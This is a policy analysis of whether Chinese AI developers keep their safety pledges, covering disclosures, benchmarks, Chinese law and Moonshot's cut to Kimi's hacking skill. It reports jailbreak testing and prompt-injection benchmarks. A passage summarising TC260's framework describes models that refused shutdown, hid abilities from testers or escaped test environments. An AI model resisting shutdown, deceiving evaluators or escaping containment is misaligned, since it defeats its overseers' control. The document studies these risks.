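The overall drop is too small to mean much, given that two reviewers left the panel and one joined between the editions, and the institute added two indicators on current harms. The fall in risk assessment from a D+ to an F is more informative, because Zhipu reported less outside testing and fewer kinds of dangerous-task tests in the same period. Those changes probably contributed to the lower grade, although the institute does not publish each reviewer's reasoning in full.

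Zhipu's D- for safety frameworks looks generous, since the company has no framework. The reviewers gave it some credit for having signed commitments, which one of them dismissed as "generic", and a little more for having a dedicated safety team. The institute also questionably compared Zhipu with the Alliance Commitments, the weaker of the company's two pledges, even though it compared Mistral, a French signatory that also has no framework, with the Seoul text. Although Zhipu's Seoul signature mattered most in this domain, the reviewers could find it only elsewhere in the evidence.

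The institute's strongest criticism was that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" about highly advanced AI. But it made the same recommendation, word for word, for Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the criticism is less specific to Zhipu than it sounds.

The institute also sets out a defence of Zhipu. Chinese companies often adapt to draft rules and official standards before these take effect, whereas American companies are more used to publishing their own policies. A shortage of voluntary documents may therefore reflect a different relationship with regulators rather than carelessness. For this reason, the institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. Its panel also includes Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

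This is a good reason not to read the D- as a measure of how dangerous Zhipu's models are. But it does little to excuse the missing framework, because Zhipu voluntarily promised in Seoul to publish one.

The same applies to the index's main weakness, which is that the institute mostly sees what companies choose to disclose. It admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety work and has to assume companies are telling the truth. Zhipu's changing answers show how unreliable that assumption can be. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would get bad grades that it might not deserve, but it would still have broken the Seoul Commitments, because the signatories also promised to publish.

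### The chief executive's signature

In October 2025 Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it. He was the only head of any of the nine companies in the 2026 index to sign. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

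The signature is some evidence that Zhang takes extreme risks seriously, because he runs a company that competes at the frontier and he publicly supported a rule that would one day restrict it. His American counterparts did not sign, though they have talked a great deal about the same risks.

Zhang's signature is much weaker evidence of what Zhipu will do. The ban he supported would apply to all developers at once, so Zhipu would not fall behind its rivals. The Seoul promise to stop is much more demanding, because Zhipu would have to keep it while its competitors carried on. The letter is also about systems that did not exist when he signed it, so it placed no limit on GLM-5 or its successors. His personal signature does not bind the company, its shareholders or whoever runs it next.

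### The other signatories

MiniMax and 01.AI have no better record than Zhipu. Both signed late, so it would be harsh to blame them for missing the Paris deadline, but Zhang and colleagues still listed no framework from either in June 2026. Much less is known about their other conduct. Neither is in the institute's index, so there are no survey answers to compare.

Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing. The other twelve, or 60 percent, had published frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also examined twelve. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight. Of the other seventeen signatories, about 70 percent had published a framework. Mistral is one of the five that had not, so the problem is not confined to China, but China is the only country with several signatories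 and no framework from any of them.

These figures count only publication, and the twelve may not have kept their other promises. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, from how a company identifies risks to who is responsible for them, and the scores were low. The wording was often so vague that a reader could not predict what a company would do in a given case, or determine later whether it had kept its word. Several American companies have also weakened their promises to pause since first publishing them.

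Even a vague framework would be an improvement on Zhipu's present position, because reviewers could criticise it. The institute's reviewers were able to criticise Meta for not disclosing its thresholds, and OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its safety advisers, because both companies had published a document.

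## What have the alliance's signatories disclosed, and can anyone check it?

In July 2025 eighteen Chinese companies reported how they were carrying out the Alliance Commitments. CAICT published the results as 43 short descriptions of common practices, which say too little about any one company for an outsider to check whether it has kept its commitments. Better evidence, most of it unflattering to the companies, comes from people who tested the models themselves or counted the test results that companies had published.

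### The July 2025 disclosures

CAICT began collecting the practices in March 2025, according to Concordia AI, and put them on a website it set up with the alliance. They fall under the six commitments: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. CAICT says the practices include the structure of safety teams, risk-management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

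The entries cover the right subjects. A company's risk baseline would be especially useful to know, since the pledge does not require anyone to publish it. But Concordia AI found the entries relatively generic and lacking detail about what individual companies do. A reader can learn that signatories set baselines, but not how much risk Alibaba or Tencent would accept.

If each of the eighteen companies had described one practice under each of the six headings, there would be 108 entries. CAICT lists 43 and calls them "typical practices" (典型实践), so it probably merged similar answers or picked the best ones. Either way, readers can't tell a company that does everything on the list from one that does two or three things.

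CAICT's 2026 report gives the number of companies that took part, 18, but not their names. The pledge has 22 signatories, so if only signatories took part, four of them reported nothing. Those four may have joined too recently to have much to report, since five companies signed in the first half of 2025. The pledge sets no deadline for disclosure, but commitment V is to disclose safety practices "proactively".

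### The companies that CAICT names

Elsewhere in the same report, CAICT names some signatories and describes what they do. It does not say whether these examples came from the disclosures, but they are much more specific than a list of common practices.

The speech-recognition company iFlytek audits its code and runs penetration tests on its model-training platform, the interfaces customers use to access its models, and its administration pages. It looks for well-known flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field. A security laboratory at Tencent has built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software components for weaknesses. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks in its infrastructure and services. Ant Group has added filters to one of its AI assistants to identify the user's intent and mood and the topic of conversation.

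None of this work, though worthwhile, is about severe risks. CAICT cites only Western organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, for methods of catching a model that deceives its testers. Just after describing the 43 practices, it credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with adding stronger safeguards when they released their most advanced models, but names no Chinese company that did the same. CAICT runs the pledge and has a strong incentive to present it favourably, so it would probably have used a Chinese example if it had a good one.

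The report is not an independent account either. In the preface, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their guidance and help with it.

The term "red-teaming" can mislead in these disclosures. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes Chinese standards, published in March 2025, that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the seventeen original signatories of the pledge helped draft the standards. A signatory could therefore truthfully report that it red-teams its models all year round, when much of that work is checking their answers on politics.

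The article also treats the standards as a fair guide to what the pledge means by safety. That is doubtful, because the pledge's testing priorities are reasoning, decision-making and reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance, and the pledge does not mention political content.

### What an outsider can check

The disclosures are self-reported, and CAICT acknowledges that they need confirming. When it launched the 2025 Framework, CAICT said it would next work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. Six months later it still described testing as a future step that could ensure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice. It suggested sandbox trials and cooperation with third parties. It also mentioned a pilot in Singapore, in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework and the organisers published a report.

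Some of the six commitments are much easier to check from outside than others.

| Alliance commitment | What an outsider can check | What only the company can show |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk management | Whether it has announced a safety team | Its risk baseline, and what it did when a model exceeded it |
| II. Model testing | How a released model responds to attacks | Whether it red-teamed the model before release, and what it found |
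| III. Data security | What it says about its training data | Its checks for poisoned data, and who has access to customers' files |
| IV. Infrastructure security | Breaches that become public | Its penetration tests and emergency plan |
| V. Transparency | Whether its documentation covers limits and risks | Whether it left out risks it knew about |
| VI. Frontier research | What it has published | What it has found but not published |

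A company could move many of its entries from the last column to the middle one with little effort. For example, a red-teaming entry such as "we use professional teams to test models before release" would fit almost any developer. The company could instead report that six testers spent three weeks on a named model before its release, that the model helped with 40 percent of their requests for attack code, and that further training cut this to 5 percent (these figures are invented). Anyone with access to the model could then try similar requests, and if it helped with 60 percent of them, the company would need to explain the difference.

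Promises about company structure sometimes leave public evidence. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, whose cloud subsidiary had promised a specialist team almost two years earlier. ByteDance may well have had such a team all along, but the public evidence for it is now better.

### Did DeepSeek drop out?

Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that DeepSeek was missing from the "second round" of commitments that July. If they are right, one of China's best-known developers had backed away from the pledge within eight months.

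An anonymous reader objected in a comment under the article that the "second round" was only the alliance's plan for follow-up work, which companies had not yet signed because it set out future tasks. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were implementing the original pledge. The comment's anonymity is a reason for caution, but part of it can be checked against the text of the 2025 Framework.

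The Framework contains seven commitments but no tasks or timetable, so it does not read like a work plan. The members of CnAISDA who launched it call it a code of conduct (行动守则) and invite public oversight.

The text CAICT published has no list of signatories. The announcement names only research institutions, and no companies, among those who launched it. It also refers to "the signatory companies" as an existing group, which suggests that CAICT carried over the signatures from December 2024. If CAICT asked no company to sign again, DeepSeek's absence is no more significant than Alibaba's or Huawei's.

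Elmgren, Singer and Guest may have known something that isn't in their text, such as who had declined an invitation. They may also have been thinking of the disclosure exercise. Four signatories apparently did not report, and DeepSeek could be one of them, although an anonymous reader's comment says it did report. CAICT could settle this by publishing the eighteen names. Until it does, there is no good evidence that DeepSeek withdrew, and the only evidence that it reported is that comment.

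DeepSeek has published more specific information elsewhere. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an assessment by the Stanford research centre CRFM of what the company reveals about its models, cites DeepSeek's account of its training data. DeepSeek wrote that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so its model may have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not deliberately added such material in the final phase of pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

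The Stanford reviewers could then identify gaps. For example, DeepSeek had not made clear which data it had itself gathered from the web and which came from existing public datasets. A reader cannot identify such gaps from a generic entry about data security.

### CAICT's own benchmark

CAICT can already test models with its AI Safety Benchmark, which it started with the alliance and more than 30 other organisations. It published the first results in April 2024. Testers ask a model questions, some plain and some disguised by one of more than 20 attack methods, and judge whether its answers are acceptable. One such method, prompt injection, hides an instruction in material that the model has to read. The benchmark has over a million test items covering legal and political red lines, data security, and social ethics.

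Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reviewed three Chinese safety benchmarks in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* in mid-2025. Two had not been updated in well over a year, but CAICT's had new results every quarter. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. One of the multimodal models came from DeepSeek.

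But CAICT does not publish which score belongs to which company. Customers cannot find out whether Baidu's model resists attacks better than Tencent's, and journalists cannot compare a company's disclosure with its results. A low score also does little damage to a company's reputation, so the company has less reason to improve before the next round.

The scope of the tests also keeps changing. According to ChinAI, the first round included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. The results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things with confidence. CAICT says language models hallucinate in more than 10 percent of their outputs. This is a serious problem for a hospital or a bank, but it has little to do with severe risks. A model that makes fewer factual errors may be more useful to someone planning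 an attack. If one quarter's test is about attacks and the next is about false statements, nobody can tell from the results whether models became safer in between.

In its survey of safety testing, CAICT classifies the benchmark under content safety, as a way to help companies stay within compliance limits. For tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, it refers to METR, an American evaluation group, and to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

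The benchmark may be getting better. In 2025, CAICT reorganised it into five areas, including frontier safety. CAICT also built more than 15,000 test items for models that write code, covering nine programming languages and thirteen attack methods. These items are much closer to a test for severe cyber risk than the hallucination round was. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) reports that the state has since begun work on another test.

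CAICT presumably knows which scores belong to which models. It could compare what a company disclosed in July 2025 with how that company's models performed, and report the result to MIIT. The companies may be more accountable to the ministry than they appear from outside, but the Framework promised public oversight, and the public has only the average scores.

### Tests by others

Outsiders can test many of these models without permission because the developers publish the weights. In September 2025 the American standards agency, NIST (2025), reported an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. The most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers worded them to get past its refusals, using a common jailbreaking technique. The American models in the comparison complied with 8 percent.

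DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, five months after it promised to red-team every model before release. It may not have tested the model, its testers may have missed a common technique, or they may have found the weakness and the company released the model anyway. Only the first would clearly break the Alliance Commitments, which require a test but not a good result. The 94 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about whether DeepSeek kept its promise, even though it is strong evidence about the model.

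The gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to attribute to bias alone, although the American government is not neutral about DeepSeek and the same evaluation scored models on how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Other testers can download the model and repeat the experiment.

Concordia AI also tests models inside China through its Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which it describes as independent. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. By August its measures of risk had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Such testing covers the severe risks that the pledge leaves out and can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't show what the developer knew at release.

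### A count of 857 releases

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of how often Chinese developers disclose safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, which it took from a Reuters report. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu.

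The firm counted a release as having a result only if the developer had published a safety evaluation that could be matched to that model. A general statement that the company tests its models would not count.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result for the specific model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
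| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Remainder, presumably some disclosure but no matching result | 13 | 1.5% |

The headline figure of 3.6 percent is weaker evidence of secrecy than it appears, because it counts every release equally. The nine companies released 857 models in under six years, or about 95 each. These cannot all have been flagships, and most were probably smaller versions, updates or specialised models for tasks such as speech. A developer that published a full safety report on its flagship and nothing on nineteen minor variants would score 5 percent.

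If only one release in twenty was a major model, there were 43 major models, and the 31 published results could cover up to 72 percent of them, compared with 3.6 percent of all releases. But the nine results available at launch could cover at most 21 percent. Even on this generous assumption, at least 34 of the 43 major models came out with no published safety result. For open-weight models, the launch figure is the more important one because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

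The count is also a poor measure of whether companies kept the pledge. It starts in 2021, more than three years before any company signed, and it includes Moonshot and StepFun, which never signed. Commitment II commits signatories to testing their models but not to publishing the results. China Economic Review notes that the companies may have tested in private.

The count casts doubt only on compliance with Commitment V, in which signatories promised to inform the public of each model's potential risks. A company could do that in a service agreement without publishing any test results, and SemiAnalysis may not have counted such a clause. But it would be hard to explain all 813 releases with no safety disclosure this way. A breakdown of releases since December 2024 by company, with flagship models listed separately, would show much more clearly whether the signatories are keeping this promise.

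### Alibaba and DeepSeek in the safety index

The Future of Life Institute grades Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu on the same public documents and survey questions. In December 2025 it placed them well behind the three leading companies, in a group with Meta and xAI. It found that the companies in this group had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures, safety frameworks and governance, such as their whistleblower policies.

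The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Alibaba and DeepSeek below Zhipu, with Alibaba scoring 0.87 out of 4, a D-. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek returned the survey, so the reviewers graded them largely on what they had made public. Alibaba still scored almost as high as Zhipu, which had answered dozens of questions, so Zhipu's rivals have little reason to complete the survey next time.

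## Do the pledges change conduct, or do law and the market?

Chinese law and ordinary commercial pressure explain most of these companies' visible safety work. The pledges themselves have had one clear effect: eighteen companies described their practices to CAICT in 2025. A pledge could make the most difference on severe risks, where the law requires little. Yet the clearest act of restraint by a Chinese developer in 2026 came from Moonshot AI, which was on neither list.

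A company keeping its pledge is not evidence that the pledge works if the law already requires the same conduct or if customers would leave without it. Any effect of the pledges should therefore show up in promises that go beyond the law and cost money to keep.

### What the law already requires

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven Chinese authorities issued in July 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, as a popular chatbot could, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It must also stop the model from producing illegal content, report such content to the authorities, and answer inspectors' questions about its training data.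 The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

The assessment relies on a bank of test questions, most of them about content. Under a national standards committee's February 2024 technical guidance, at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones.

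Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Since November 2025, they have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure.

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, overlaps most with the Alliance Commitments. It requires companies that run networks to name a person responsible for security, monitor their systems, encrypt and back up important data, and prepare an emergency plan. Much of Alliance commitments I, III and IV repeats these requirements. A company that encrypts its customers' files is keeping its promise, but the law would require it to do so even if it had promised nothing.

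| Conduct | Chinese law | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Test a public chatbot's answers before launch | Required | Alliance II, for a wider range of tests |
| Label AI-generated content | Required since September 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Name a person responsible for security, encrypt data, prepare an emergency plan | Required since 2017 | Alliance I, III and IV |
| Report serious cybersecurity incidents | Required within hours | Not mentioned |
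| Assess whether a model helps with biological, chemical or cyber attacks | No general requirement | Seoul I |
| Withhold a model whose risk is above a threshold | No general requirement | Seoul IV |

Only the last two rows are a good test of whether a pledge changes conduct. Zhipu made both promises but has published no threshold, so there is no sign of a strong effect there.

### Which severe risks the law leaves out

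Chinese law mostly regulates the content a model produces for the public. A chatbot that gives a user instructions for making a nerve agent has produced illegal content, and its developer has to fix it. Seoul signatories have also pledged to find out whether a model could help a chemist who has removed its safeguards, but the Interim Measures do not require this.

They also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A company could train a very capable model and use it internally for months, for example to write code or design its successor, without registering it. Loss of control could begin during that period. Incident-reporting rules don't require companies to report a worrying laboratory test result either, because it isn't a cybersecurity incident until something goes wrong on a real system.

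The Measures do not mention open weights. A company that runs a public chatbot must register it, but the Measures were written for services, and a file of parameters that anyone can download is not obviously a service.

Chinese law has at least begun to address what AI systems do. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), described China's approach as a series of small steps. The country has had an algorithm register since 2022, and in 2026 regulators turned from what AI says to how it acts. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the government is turning general principles into concrete rules for AI agents, including some that leave decisions with the user.

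### National guidance and promised laws

The most advanced official thinking on severe risk is in a non-binding document, the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) released it on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is separate from the companies' 2025 Framework, and no company has to sign it.

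TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate and might develop faster than humans can foresee or control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and entered real external systems. It also warns that AI lets people with little skill carry out complex cyberattacks. The committee wants experts to work on common norms for catastrophic risks, a category that the Alliance Commitments never mention.

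By September 2026, the official guidance was stronger on loss of control than the companies' own pledges. CAICT had removed the subject from those pledges fourteen months earlier.

Officials also acknowledge that there are things they cannot yet check. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC data and technology centre, said that regular professional testing was still missing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards. In the same article, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. The 2025 disclosures lacked this kind of verification. If regulators built it, a company's statement that it red-teams its models would mean much more, but regulators would deserve the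 credit.

MIIT's own project is less ambitious. In July 2026 a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help build a new safety benchmark, separate from CAICT's. Chen reported that it would measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. The standard behind the CAC's registration process also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the benchmark is probably based on the same list. Such a benchmark would help companies pass registration but add little testing for biological weapons risks or for models that deceive their testers.

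Binding law may eventually go further. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Covering the whole life cycle could bring training and internal use under the law for the first time. But the State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and no comprehensive law followed. The new promise gives companies a reason to expect stricter rules and perhaps to prepare for them, but it cannot explain anything they did before November 2026.

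### How a pledge can become a rule

An industry pledge can become binding without a legislative vote. An association first gets companies to agree on a set of practices, then writes them up as a group standard that its members may adopt. A ministry or standards committee can turn that into an industry or national standard. Regulators then use the standard when deciding whether to approve a product, so a company that ignores it risks being refused approval, even if the standard is officially voluntary.

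Tang Ning, of a Chinese cybersecurity industry alliance, told CNR how the middle of this path works. Associations can publish case studies, share incident reports, and bring users and security companies together to write group standards, some of which become industry or national standards. The question-bank tests started partway along a similar path, as a standards committee's technical guidance in 2024, and became a national standard a year later.

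The best-known example of a pledge that led to rules is the AIIA's 2019 joint pledge. Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that pledge.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | Lawmakers discuss a draft civil code provision against deepfakes that misuse a person's likeness |
| June to August 2019 | AIIA circulates its joint pledge for comment, then issues it |
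| September 2019 | MIIT summons the owner of Zao, a face-swapping app that had spread very quickly |
| November 2019 | The CAC and two other authorities issue rules that require labels on deepfake audio and video |
| 2019 and 2020 | Alliance working groups led by CAICT officials make recommendations |
| August 2021 | The CAC publishes draft rules on recommendation algorithms |
| January 2022 | The CAC publishes draft rules on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and similar material |
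| March 2022 | The rules on recommendation algorithms take effect |
| January 2023 | The deep synthesis rules take effect |

The sequence of events is consistent with Singer's claim about recommendation algorithms. The pledge came two years before the draft rules, and MIIT, which guides the alliance, was one of the four authorities that issued the final rules. People who had worked on the pledge were well placed to advise on the rules.

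For deepfakes, the order of events gives much less reason to think the pledge had an effect. Lawmakers were already working on the problem before AIIA circulated its draft, and a binding duty to label deepfakes followed within months of the final pledge. The Zao affair, in which millions of people uploaded their faces to an app with alarming terms of use, gave regulators a more obvious reason to act than the pledge did.

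The content is a weak match too. The 2019 pledge lists general principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and human control. The rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to register their algorithms, let users switch off personalised recommendations, and protect delivery workers from algorithms that set unreasonable targets. These rules are compatible with a principle of fairness, but nobody could have predicted them from it. The provision on delivery workers more likely came from public outrage in September 2020, after a Chinese magazine's investigation showed how platforms drove riders to speed through traffic.

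The CAC led the work on both sets of rules, while the alliance belongs to MIIT's network. A regulator can borrow ideas from another ministry's industry body, but Singer devotes only two sentences to the link and cites no document or interview that shows it. Wording carried over from the pledge into the rules, or an account from one of the drafters, would be good evidence.

China would almost certainly have regulated both technologies without the pledge. The pledge was probably an early sign of officials' concerns, and it may have helped some of them develop their ideas. Companies can still use a pledge to anticipate which topics regulation might cover and prepare. But the 2019 text gave little idea of what companies would have to do, and the 2024 text may prove just as poor a guide to any future limit on severe risk.

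### More pledges, not stronger ones

Chinese companies have kept adding new pledges to their older ones since 2024. In July 2026 an industry association published a pact on how AI agents should collect, process and use personal data. According to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026), the first signatories were Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's Volcano Engine and 27 other companies. At the same time, the association released a pact for the small apps that run inside larger ones such as WeChat.

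On 4 November 2026 CAICT and nineteen other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures. Four cover trust, security, internal oversight and users' rights. The other four cover connecting agents to one another, making them compatible across companies, using them in industry, and widening access to them.

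| Company | Alliance Commitments, December 2024 | Agent data pact, July 2026 | Agent convention, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baidu | Yes | Yes | Not named in reports |
| ByteDance (Volcano Engine) | Yes | Yes | Not named in reports |
| Huawei | Yes | Not named in reports | Yes |
| Xiaomi | No | Not named in reports | Yes |

Alibaba and Tencent have signed at least three pledges in under two years. None of the later texts is known to cancel or renew the Alliance Commitments. Each new pledge addresses the companies' latest products. The 2024 pledge was mostly about models, and by 2026 the companies were selling agents.

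In the 2024 text, the companies promised research on "uncontrollable elements" in agents. The 2025 Framework omitted agents, and the November convention covers them again, but its reported measures concern hackers, privacy and management. None resembles a promise to withhold an agent that its developer cannot control.

The July pact also shows that a pledge can follow a law. China's Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since November 2021 and already applies to an agent that reads someone's messages. The pact is useful because it can help companies agree on what the law means for a new product, but it is not evidence of restraint beyond what the law requires.

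Signing three pledges places little burden on a large company, and because the pledges overlap, each is harder to follow up. A journalist who asks Tencent about its safety commitments in 2027 will have to specify which ones. In the November convention, the companies agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public, much as they had in the 2025 Framework. The public still cannot see which companies contributed to the 2025 disclosures, so a second promise of public oversight means little until the companies have kept the first.

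### Moonshot's restraint

Comparing signatories with non-signatories would be the best way to isolate the effect of the pledges, but only two of the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count, Moonshot and StepFun, had not signed the Alliance Commitments. Even with figures for each company, a single new safety report from Moonshot could change the result. The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't allow this comparison, because all three Chinese companies in it have signed at least one pledge.

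The most informative individual case is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. There is no sign that Moonshot has joined either pledge since January 2026, when CAICT's total was 22. Moonshot may have signed one of the 2026 agent pacts, since reports on them do not name every company, but those pacts do not cover what it did with this model.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's own account. As the company trained the model further, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which Moonshot had not intended. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks used later in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. It removed both before training the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding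 tasks.

To measure the effect of the data removal, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control of the program so that it could run any code. A version trained with that data included succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had succeeded on 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

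Moonshot's restraint was real but small. The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, instead of the 57.5 it would have risen without the removal, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would do better than the unfiltered one if it had five attempts instead of three. Real tasks differ, and the model may now be unable to do some of them however often it tries, but a 9.5-point reduction might still give little protection.

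Moonshot also said it aims not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

This is closer to a Seoul threshold than anything Zhipu has published. An outsider can understand it and could in principle test it by comparing the model with its closed rivals. But it is a poor limit on danger because it is relative: whenever OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot's limit rises a few months later. A downloaded model also has no operator to refuse requests or ban users, so "no worse than what is already public" understates the added risk.

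Zhipu, which signed both pledges, is the obvious comparison. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were available for download by late October 2026. Axios had described the model as nearly as good at hacking as leading models. Zhipu is not known to have published a comparable account of what it removed, or of how the model scored with and without the removal, so a company that made no pledges has told the public more on this issue than Zhipu has.

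Moonshot's case shows that a company can show restraint without signing a pledge, and Zhipu's record shows that signing does not guarantee it. But Moonshot's case alone cannot show that pledges have no effect. The Seoul text may have helped to spread the idea that developers should test for dangerous abilities and act on the results, and Moonshot's staff could have absorbed that idea without signing anything.

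### Why might Moonshot have done it?

Chinese law is a plausible reason. On 16 October 2026, a week before Moonshot's release, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malware with AI, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. Moonshot was about to publish a model that was very good at exploits, so it had an obvious reason to show that it had been careful.

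But the draft was published too late to have caused the data removal. Moonshot had to change the data before the later stages of training, which must have started well over a week before release for a model with around three trillion parameters. The company may have had earlier warning. Two people cited in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* said the commerce ministry had discussed limits on foreign downloads of model weights with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that summer. News of such talks spreads quickly among a handful of rival laboratories in the same city.

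Foreign governments had also embarrassed the company. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that American and British agencies tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out cyberattacks. NIST scored K3 at 32 percent on an American test of exploit writing and ranked it above GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks. Moonshot's 33 percent for K3 comes from a different test. K3 was still far behind the best comparison models, which achieved full control in an average of 20 out of 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, while K3 achieved it in none. A successor that scored about two and a half times as high as K3 on Moonshot's own test was certain to attract more attention.

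Customers probably mattered less because they put pressure on Moonshot than because their preferences limited how much business it could lose through restraint. Most of them want a model that writes good code, and Moonshot took care to keep that ability while removing a skill that few customers pay for. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on one test of coding agents, against 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Had the removal ruined the model's coding, Moonshot would have faced a decision much more like the one that Seoul's commitment IV is meant to govern, and nobody knows what it would have done.

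Reputation can also give a company reason to be open without a pledge. The comparison of the two versions gave Moonshot favourable headlines around the world, at a time when many people outside China distrusted Chinese models.

The simplest explanation may be that K3's hacking ability jumped from 33 percent, which was easy to ignore, to 90 percent, and that the people who saw the higher number were worried by it. This would be encouraging, since it would mean that some developers act on a bad result because they understand it. But that response is unreliable, because it depends on who makes the decision and how much they would lose by acting.

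### Once the weights are public

Open-weight release limits every AI safeguard, whether it comes from a pledge, a law or a company's own principles. TC260 notes in its framework that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that the developer cannot repair all the copies at once.

Removing data before training, as Moonshot did, is one of the few safety measures that remain in place when the weights are released. A model that never learned a skill is hard to misuse, unlike one that has only learned to refuse, though someone with the right data and enough computing power could teach it the skill. K3.1 Pro, at 81 percent, had still learned most of this skill from ordinary code.

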